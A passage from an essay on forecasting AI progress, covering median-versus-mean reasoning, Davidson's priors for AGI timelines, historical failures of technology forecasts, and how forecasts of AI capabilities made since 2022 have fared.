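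METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's own help with the research. This is evidence for the feedback loop behind the argument for an intelligence explosion, but a twofold speed-up doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, if each improvement led to half of another, the total would be two, so progress would double and then stop accelerating. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding.

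METR's estimate also makes the threshold explanation of the mathematics results more plausible, because a doubling in the pace of improvement is far too small to explain a seventyfold rise in solved problems by itself. The estimate is only a rough guide, since it covers one company and many kinds of task.

### Why the median can hide a break

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that world output grows by 2.5% a year for the next 20 years, and a 10% chance that AI raises growth to 30% a year. In the first case output ends up 1.6 times as large as today, and in the second 190 times. The median, the value that the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, is 1.6. The mean weights each outcome by its probability:

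0.9 × 1.64 + 0.1 × 190 ≈ 20

This forecaster gives a break a one in ten chance, and the break accounts for over nine-tenths of her mean. Her median does not reflect this possibility, and it would stay the same even if she raised the probability to 49%.

| Chance of a break | Growth after it | Break begins | Median output in 20 years | Mean output in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | now | 1.6 × | 20 × |
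| 10% | 30% | in 10 years | 1.6 × | 3.2 × |
| 10% | 20% | now | 1.6 × | 5.3 × |
| 49% | 30% | now | 1.6 × | 94 × |
| 51% | 30% | now | 190 × | 98 × |

Surveys of economists usually report medians, and a median close to the trend doesn't show whether respondents considered AI. To find out, researchers have to ask them for the probability of a break from the trend, or at least for the top 5% of their range.

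The mean also has a problem, because it depends almost entirely on unknown details of the unlikely case. Delaying the break by ten years cuts the mean from 20 to 3.2, even though the forecaster is just as confident that the break will come. A mean of 20 is also far from both of the outcomes she thinks possible. Giving the two cases and the probability of each is more informative.

### Where the ten per cent could come from

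Tom Davidson proposed a way to set that probability in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) would seem to someone who knew when the research began and how much effort had gone into it, but not how well it was going. By AGI he meant AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost.

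The method treats each year of research as a trial that can succeed or fail. Let f be the chance of success in the first year. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next one is

1 / (1/f + n)

and the chance of at least one success within the next k years is

k / (1/f + n + k − 1)

Setting f to one half gives Laplace's rule of succession, which produces implausibly high probabilities here. If AI research began with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the rule implies a 50% chance of reaching AGI in the first year and a 98% chance by 2020. Davidson therefore chose f based on how often researchers achieve other very ambitious goals. His central value was about 1 in 300, with a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The last column below applies the same formula to the present, assuming that no AI meets his definition of AGI by the end of 2026.

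| Chance of success in the first year | AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2046, as seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.8% |

Davidson also counted trials by the amount of research and by the computing power available. Both have grown quickly, so recent years contain many more trials than the 1960s did, which raises the probability. Combining the versions, he estimated a probability of about 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

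These figures are useful mainly for answering someone who considers AGI this century too strange to deserve any probability. Otherwise, they largely reflect the forecaster's choice of f. With f at 1 in 300, seventy years of failure lower the chance for the next year only to 1 in 370. The choice of f depends on which other research projects one considers comparable, and the Millennium Prize forecasts showed how much that judgment can vary.

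The method also deliberately ignores evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. In the calendar version, 2026 counts as one more year without AGI and lowers the chance as much as any other such year would at that point, even though AI proved the Riemann hypothesis that year. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people to update. If someone starts from 5% and thinks the events of 2026 were ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2046 as in one where it doesn't, the odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19, or about 34%. The factor of ten is a judgment, and it affects the answer more than the formula does.

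AGI would not necessarily bring growth of 30% a year, either, so the forecaster also has to estimate the chance that it would. If she puts that chance at one half, she gives the break a weight of about 17%, half of the 34%, and her median for 2046 is still 1.6 times today's output.

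## How earlier forecasts of technology failed

Past mistakes about technology should partly determine how much weight a forecaster gives to a possible break with the present. Popular collections of bad predictions mostly show experts dismissing something that later happened. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke attributed these mistakes to two failures. A failure of nerve happens when forecasters have all the facts they need but refuse to accept what follows from them. A failure of imagination happens when they reason well from the known facts but don't allow for the most important ones, which nobody has discovered yet.

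### Newcomb, Rutherford and some invented quotations

Clarke's main example of failed nerve was Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer. Newcomb argued in *The Independent* in October 1903 that a bigger flying machine would only be harder to lift, because doubling its length, width and height gives the wings four times the area but makes the machine eight times as heavy. He doubted that steel, cloth and wire, driven by electricity or steam, could ever make a successful aircraft. Eight weeks later the Wright brothers flew one made of wood, cloth and wire, with a petrol engine.

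Newcomb's scaling argument is sound, but it shows only that some size limit exists, and he hadn't worked out what it was. Lift also rises with the square of speed, so a heavier machine can compensate by flying faster. People usually quote him without his qualification that the twentieth century might well discover new natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than any bird. Although he allowed for such discoveries, he was wrong about facts that were already known.

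In September 1933, according to *The Times*, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew. Nearly all the particles that physicists fired at atomic nuclei to break them up missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. He did not know that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, which then releases more neutrons that can split others. Chemists in Berlin discovered this splitting in December 1938, a year after Rutherford died, and the first reactor ran in 1942. Rutherford seems to have been less certain in private. According to Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, he had said that this research might one day matter to the country's defence.

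Several well-known stories about experts underestimating technology are false or misleading. People presumably like them because they make experts look too timid. Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office, did not declare in 1899 that everything that could be invented had been invented, and his report for that year described a growing number of patents. Nobody has found a record of Thomas Watson of IBM estimating in 1943 that the world needed five computers. The story probably goes back to 1953, when his son told shareholders that IBM had expected five orders from a sales trip and received 18. Ken Olsen, who ran the computer maker DEC, did say in 1977 that nobody needed a computer at home, but he later explained that he meant one that controlled the house.

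Clarke's first law is also based on a selective sample. According to the law, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) quotes it, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". Clarke had collected examples of scientists who were wrong. Such collections leave out the many scientists who correctly told inventors that a perpetual-motion machine was impossible.

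Clarke also listed inventions that people had imagined long before they could build them, and contrasted them with surprises such as X-rays. Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future* reproduces the list, which includes cars, submarines, telephones and spaceships, but also immortality, levitation, telepathy and talking to the dead. Roughly half of the list has come true. A forecaster who tries to avoid failures of imagination by believing in more imagined inventions will therefore believe in many that never come true.

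### Promises that came too early

Clarke himself made the opposite mistake. Karnofsky recounts in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that in 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers to be all over Mars by 1983. By then, only two American landers had done much work there. In 1960 he imagined that huge factories would use fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century.

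According to an essay on futurists by the programmer Dan Luu, the physicist Gerard O'Neill forecast in 1981 that there would be many space colonies by about 2010, with new ones under construction every year. He expected that a fleet of reusable spacecraft, smaller than the world's fleet of airliners, would be able to carry several hundred million people a year into space and back. In 2026 about ten people live in space at a time. O'Neill had studied earlier futurists' mistakes and concluded that they had underestimated spaceflight, but he corrected for this just as rapid progress in spaceflight was ending.

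Early AI researchers also made ambitious predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. The theorem prediction came true in 1996 on a generous reading, when a program settled a 60-year-old question in algebra, but not until 2026 on a strict one. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he said the magazine had misquoted him.

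Kurzweil's forecast of economic growth is easier to check, because he gave a number. In January 2001 he wrote that the US economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year, which he called the Federal Reserve's speed limit. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), interprets this as a forecast of at least 3.5% annual growth from about 2002. Between then and 2024, growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil also expected recessions to become shallow and short, but the deepest recession since the 1930s came seven years later. He omitted the paragraph about growth from later reprints.

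Kurzweil wrote about what the economy was capable of and gave no starting date, but his theory implied accelerating growth, which did not follow. In his 2024 book he acknowledges the puzzle and argues that official statistics miss the value of free digital products. He puts the benefit of social media to American users at over $1 trillion a year. This explains only a small part of the shortfall. US output grew by about 2.1% a year from 2001 to 2024. At 3.5% it would have ended up about 35% larger, a difference of roughly $10 trillion a year, or ten times his figure for social media. Other free products would add something, but they would have to add a great deal to close the gap. Computers did keep improving rapidly over those years, but Kurzweil was wrong to expect the whole economy to speed up with them.

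### Brooks's seven errors

Brooks, who had run MIT's main AI laboratory, published a list of seven errors in September 2017 because he thought that people were hysterical about AI:

- People overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.
- They imagine future AI as magic, with no limits.
- They see a machine perform one task and credit it with the broader competence that a person who performed the task would have.
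- They take words such as "learn" and "read" to mean the same for machines as for people.
- They expect exponential growth to continue.
- They add one new technology to a world that otherwise stays the same.
- They forget how slowly new equipment replaces old.

Brooks used an example from his own fundraising to show that exponential growth can stop. The memory in a $400 iPod doubled every year from 2003 to 2007, from 10 gigabytes to 160. By that trend, a 2017 model would have had about 160,000 gigabytes. The best iPhone that year had 256 and cost more than $400. The growth stopped because an iPod could already hold anyone's music collection, not because engineers had reached a physical limit.

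Much of what Brooks wrote about AI itself is now out of date. He reported that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and concluded that AI was a long way from improving AI. Since then, AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis in a form a computer can check, and METR has attributed most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI's help with research. Brooks also noted that a program that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of saying whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Ordinary chatbots now answer such questions. He thought each new subject needed its own specially built learning system, but one general model now handles law, code and mathematics.

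Brooks's warning about exponentials was sensible, but he applied it badly. He called the success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, an isolated event and said no law guaranteed that others would follow, but AI then improved fairly steadily for nine years. He criticised people for assuming that the growth rate would stay constant, yet in several of his own arguments he assumed that AI would remain only as capable as it was in 2017. He did expect people to underestimate AI in the long run, but he thought the long run was much further away.

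The point about slow replacement has held up better. A driverless van covered 20 kilometres of a public German motorway in 1987, but 30 years later Brooks could find no commercial deployment of driverless vehicles. Waymo's share of US ride-hailing trips was still tiny at the end of 2024. Brooks also found new factories running on controllers designed in 1968 to imitate electrical relays. One big manufacturer of this equipment told him it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years.

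Brooks used films to illustrate the error of imagining a new technology in an otherwise unchanged world. In *Bicentennial Man*, a robot that can walk and talk serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, a detective calls an almost perfectly human android from a coin-operated phone. The film-makers imagined the hardest invention but left out far easier ones. Brooks's criticism closely resembles the charge that discussions of the singularity imagine today's world with better machines in it, though he directed it mainly at pessimists who fear that a superintelligence will take the world by surprise.

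### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Cases like these can't show which mistake is more common, because anyone can collect examples of either. A fairer method is to score every forecast on a complete list.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Muehlhauser (2016) describes the method in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, which required the innovation to have arrived. About 45% of the forecasts met this standard. The experts gave their best ratings to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive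 use of computers in business, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. They also published a second list of less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The upper end of that range is odds of 5 to 1 in favor, or 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the first list were even more likely. Muehlhauser reasonably concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

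The main weakness is that no one asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same items, so nobody knows what a good score would have been. Some items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, were also too vague to mark reliably.

Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He suggested that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters only had to expect this to continue.

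### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found the same difference in a separate set of forecasts. They extracted 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a thriller. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1, with four to ten of them judging each one. A statement counted as entirely true only if the technology existed somewhere in the world as a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in at least experimental use. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about guns, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

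This rule is generous, since a weapon could pass without any army having adopted it. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became "will happen". Some of the statements contradict each other, so one of them was bound to be right however the technology turned out. For example, one source said that aircraft would not carry laser weapons and two said that they would. The sources also disagreed about electromagnetic guns.

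Kott and Perconti contrast their result of 76% with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. That study counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so an event predicted 20 years ahead had to happen 14 to 26 years later. Kott and Perconti counted a technology that came early as a success. Much of the gap between the two results may therefore reflect different scoring rules rather than better forecasting.

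### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. They reduced each to a single date, for instance by taking the middle of a range. Most of the dates were still in the future, so they looked for patterns instead of scoring accuracy. Just over a third of the predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 that had already failed followed a similar pattern. This supports the joke that AI is always 20 years away. The predictions did not support another joke, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

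Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates for strong AI, rests on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the column they used recorded how people had reached a prediction, not whether they were experts. Brooks and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. In Armstrong's new breakdown, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on general AI put strong AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

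People who publish a date may also be unusual. The database counts a survey of computer scientists from the early 1970s as one prediction, though dozens of people answered it and most of them thought human-level AI was at least 50 years away. Their forecast, which hardly anyone quotes, has so far been much better than Simon's forecast of 20 years.

### Conflicting marks for futurists

Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to assess the predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for correct forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and marked each prediction it found as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The table covers predictions for 30 or more years ahead. Karnofsky's scores leave out the ambiguous predictions, and the fifth column counts them as misses.

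| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Score | Score if ambiguous ones are misses | Score on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave them the average timeframe of the same author's dated predictions. This is the main weakness, since there is no definite date by which a prediction without a deadline has failed. The marking also depends on whether the marker recognises a success. Gavin Leech, who worked on the project, writes that he often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under another name.

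Karnofsky calls this record "fine". He has a stake in the answer, because he wants people to take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. But he argues only that forecasts which are right about half the time on hard questions deserve attention when the stakes are high.

Luu judged forecasters much more harshly. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and marked their predictions strictly as written. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%, while several others were too vague to mark. Luu worked alone and read only about half of Kaku's book. He attributes the success of better forecasters to detailed knowledge of a subject, but he admits that he chose those forecasters from memory, so this explanation is less secure than his low marks for the others.

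The two verdicts conflict less than they seem, because Kurzweil is the only forecaster they both assess. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86%. Karnofsky cites studies of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. Roughly half of the predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true, but for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Luu graded the predictions behind the 86% figure and got 7%. Some of these scores come from different predictions, and Luu gives no credit for "weakly true". When someone predicts a device by 2009 and a clumsy version goes on sale to a few enthusiasts, Karnofsky gives credit and Luu doesn't. Luu's rule is better for deciding whether to rely on a forecast for a specific date, and Karnofsky's is better for deciding whether the forecaster was roughly right about what was coming.

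The economist Bryan Caplan has the best score in Luu's essay. He had won 23 bets out of 23, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. He was lucky at least once, since he bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. Luu notes that betting this way can never predict a major change until it is almost certain.

### What experts in the 1970s expected of the 2020s

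In August 1974, *Saturday Review/World* asked prominent people to describe 2024. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov (1974), in *The World in 50 Years*, foresaw a "universal information system" that would give everyone a miniature computer terminal with access to any book, magazine or fact. He thought it was more than 50 years away. By 2024, billions of people had carried something close to it in their pockets for over a decade, though copyright still restricts access to many books. He also expected fusion power by 2024 and thought industry on the Moon and asteroids would probably be under way.

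Retrospectives are sometimes unfair to him. Fast Company Middle East's *Worried about the future?* reports that he expected the world of 2024 to be divided into industrial zones and green ones, but he wrote in his essay that this division would be complete only "long after 2024". Leaving out a date can make a forecaster look too bold, whereas Newcomb looked too timid because a qualification was left out.

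Other contributors also overestimated progress in space. *The Future At 50* (Rosen, 2024) counts the astronaut Neil Armstrong's description of cities on the Moon among the clear misses. Forecasts about society were more mixed. Bunk's *50 Years Later* recalls that a former US education commissioner imagined a 2024 paper addressed to "Madam President", while the writer and former ambassador Clare Boothe Luce expected women to earn a little more but still struggle in a man's world. Luce was right that no woman would be president. The former speechwriter Emmet John Hughes thought the odds were "not overwhelmingly against" Quebec's secession from Canada. Quebec is still part of Canada, but 49.4% of its voters voted for sovereignty in 1995, so his forecast was better than the outcome suggests.

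Two years later, *National Geographic* put similar questions to five thinkers. Only a few of their forecasts had dates, so 2026 is a convenient time to review them rather than a deadline. As College Towns recounts, Asimov correctly predicted that everyone would be able to communicate instantly with everyone else, but he also predicted underground cities and colonies in space. Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, correctly predicted that birth rates would fall as poor countries grew richer, at a time when many people feared overpopulation. He and the city planner Edmund Bacon wrongly expected oil to run out soon. Like many of the people who wrote to ARCO that year, they had assumed that the energy crisis would continue.

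### Too much change or too little?

On lists of dated forecasts, experts overestimated progress more often than they underestimated it. More than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener predicted missed the deadline. But these lists could hardly have shown anything else, because a forecast that something will exist by 2000 can fail only by expecting too much, and an invention that nobody predicted isn't on the list. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their own study. Measuring the opposite error would require listing the important technologies of 2020 and checking how many of them forecasters had foreseen in the 1990s, which none of these studies did. Collections of famous blunders have the reverse bias, since they consist mostly of predictions that something would never happen.

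The difference between fields is better established, because it appears in both scored studies that looked for it and in the forecasts of the 1970s. People expected too much of space travel, transport, energy and cities. They did much better on computing and communication, and when they were wrong there, they often expected things too late, as Sakharov did. The economist John Kay reached a similar conclusion in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). Someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

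Forecasts that succeeded and forecasts that failed often used the same method. Extending a past growth rate worked for computers for decades but failed for travel speeds. In *Future Shock* (1970), the writer Alvin Toffler invited readers to continue a curve that rose from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit. Airliners today are no faster than they were in 1970. The reason may be partly physical. Brooks points out that a chip only has to detect whether a charge is present, so engineers could keep halving the charge until they approached the scale of individual electrons. Passengers can't be made smaller in this way, and doubling their speed takes four times the energy.

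AI has features of both groups. It runs on computers, which forecasters have predicted most accurately, but Simon's forecasts of AI were as premature as O'Neill's forecasts of space colonies. Its effect on the economy also depends on power stations, factories and laws, and Kurzweil's growth forecast failed even though computers kept improving.

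## Whether forecasters have expected too little of AI since 2022

Since 2022, several groups of forecasters have made numerical predictions about what AI would be able to do by a given date, and many of those dates have passed. If people assume too readily that the future will resemble the present, their forecasts of AI should have been too low more often than too high. Most were too low, though people who followed AI closely missed by much less, and some of the best-known forecasts from inside the industry were too high.

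### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the tournament ended. Most of the 172 questions concern later dates, but 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

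Four of these concerned test results. Three were about AI's results on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; and QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI reached.

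| Result reached | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are closer to one big surprise than to four, because much the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

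The same people expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50, and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and experts 60 times. So the participants were not reluctant to predict change in general. They expected too much from new industrial plants and too little from software, as forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s often had.

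On questions about AI, superforecasters were less accurate than experts, but across the resolved questions they were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. A good overall record was therefore a poor guide to who would be right about AI.

The same difference appeared in an earlier experiment, in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters at first forecast scores that were too low, and the actual score on the MATH test was in the far upper tail of their forecasts. By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

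### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about the coming year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results. The respondents were very different from the tournament's participants. AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

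| Question | When the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
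| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI concludes that the median forecasts of test scores were mostly right, with Cybench as the one clear miss. That is slightly generous, because Epoch AI judged the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best score was 66.3%, but later corrected the score to 72.6%, which makes the miss bigger than the one on SWE-bench. Even so, two forecasts were almost exact and one was too high, so these respondents did not consistently expect too little.

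They did much worse on revenue, which was almost double the median forecast. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench contained it, but only 58% of those for revenue did, which means many people's revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

The respondents also expected four or five times as many Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but the share rose by only about half. They may have assumed that the public would soon be as absorbed in AI as they were.

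### Forecasts for 2026 so far

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, have repeated the exercise for 2026. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* covers test scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. Entries closed on 25 January, and the full results won't be available until the end of the year. Some other forecasts for 2026 have already proved wrong.

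In late 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. That was about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

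The leap was smaller than it sounds. A commenter on the institute's post points out that the set had 15 problems, so 33% means five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The result probably reflects real progress, but it isn't evidence of five years' worth.

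Many of the 2026 forecasts use METR's "time horizon". METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, forecast that the 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra concluded in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast was much too low and that the horizon would probably exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. Measurement was already very uncertain, because METR had so few long tasks that its 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

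Progress nearly overtook the expert panel's forecasts too. Between 20 April and 11 May, its members forecast the best 80% horizon by the end of 2026, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. That was above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

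### How far expectations have moved

The panel's longer-range views have changed less than these surprises might suggest. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, its members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On that scale, electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

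Despite those averages, forecasters saw a large chance of enormous change. In the 2026 survey, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 31.5%. People who simply assumed that the future would look like the present would have given much lower figures.

The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, and 2050 as the middle date if that happened. Together, these imply only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, so the date is easy to misread on its own. It also depends on what members will be willing to call AGI, and their agreement could come later than the technology.

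In 2022, the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but on some questions they now expect faster progress. In spring 2026, their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Five years later, driverless cars provided only a tiny share of US ride-hailing trips. Hospitals still train radiologists, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that they should stop because AI would probably do better within five years.

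AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's forecast as a miss, along with three more recent ones about 2025: that AI would write 90% of code, that AI agents would join the workforce, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year. Of the five forecasts the site has settled, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often people in the industry are right. The verdict on agents is also debatable, since by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year.

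Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, is kinder to company leaders. He compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He thinks anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. He says he underestimated progress too, although critics had said his March 2025 article on AGI repeated industry hype. Todd treats a forecast that comes true a year late as nearly right, whereas the ledger counts it as a failure.

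Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues have revised their dates in both directions. In their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered that the single most likely year, but their medians were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of them on Astral Codex Ten, suggests reading the scenario as a fast case at about the 80th percentile.

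At first, progress fell behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* had predicted that the SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the AI Futures Project's model but only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, because that curve contained an error. In August 2026 the group raised its overall estimate to 70–90%, but noted that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

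Then METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%.

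The table tracks the median dates of Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. An "automated coder" is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The dates for the automated coder come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

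| Forecast made | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The milestones differ, so only the changes within each one are strictly comparable. A reviewer in February 2026 would have called the pace predicted in "AI 2027" too fast, but by November might have called it about right. It is too early to judge its central forecast.

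### Why the forecasts missed

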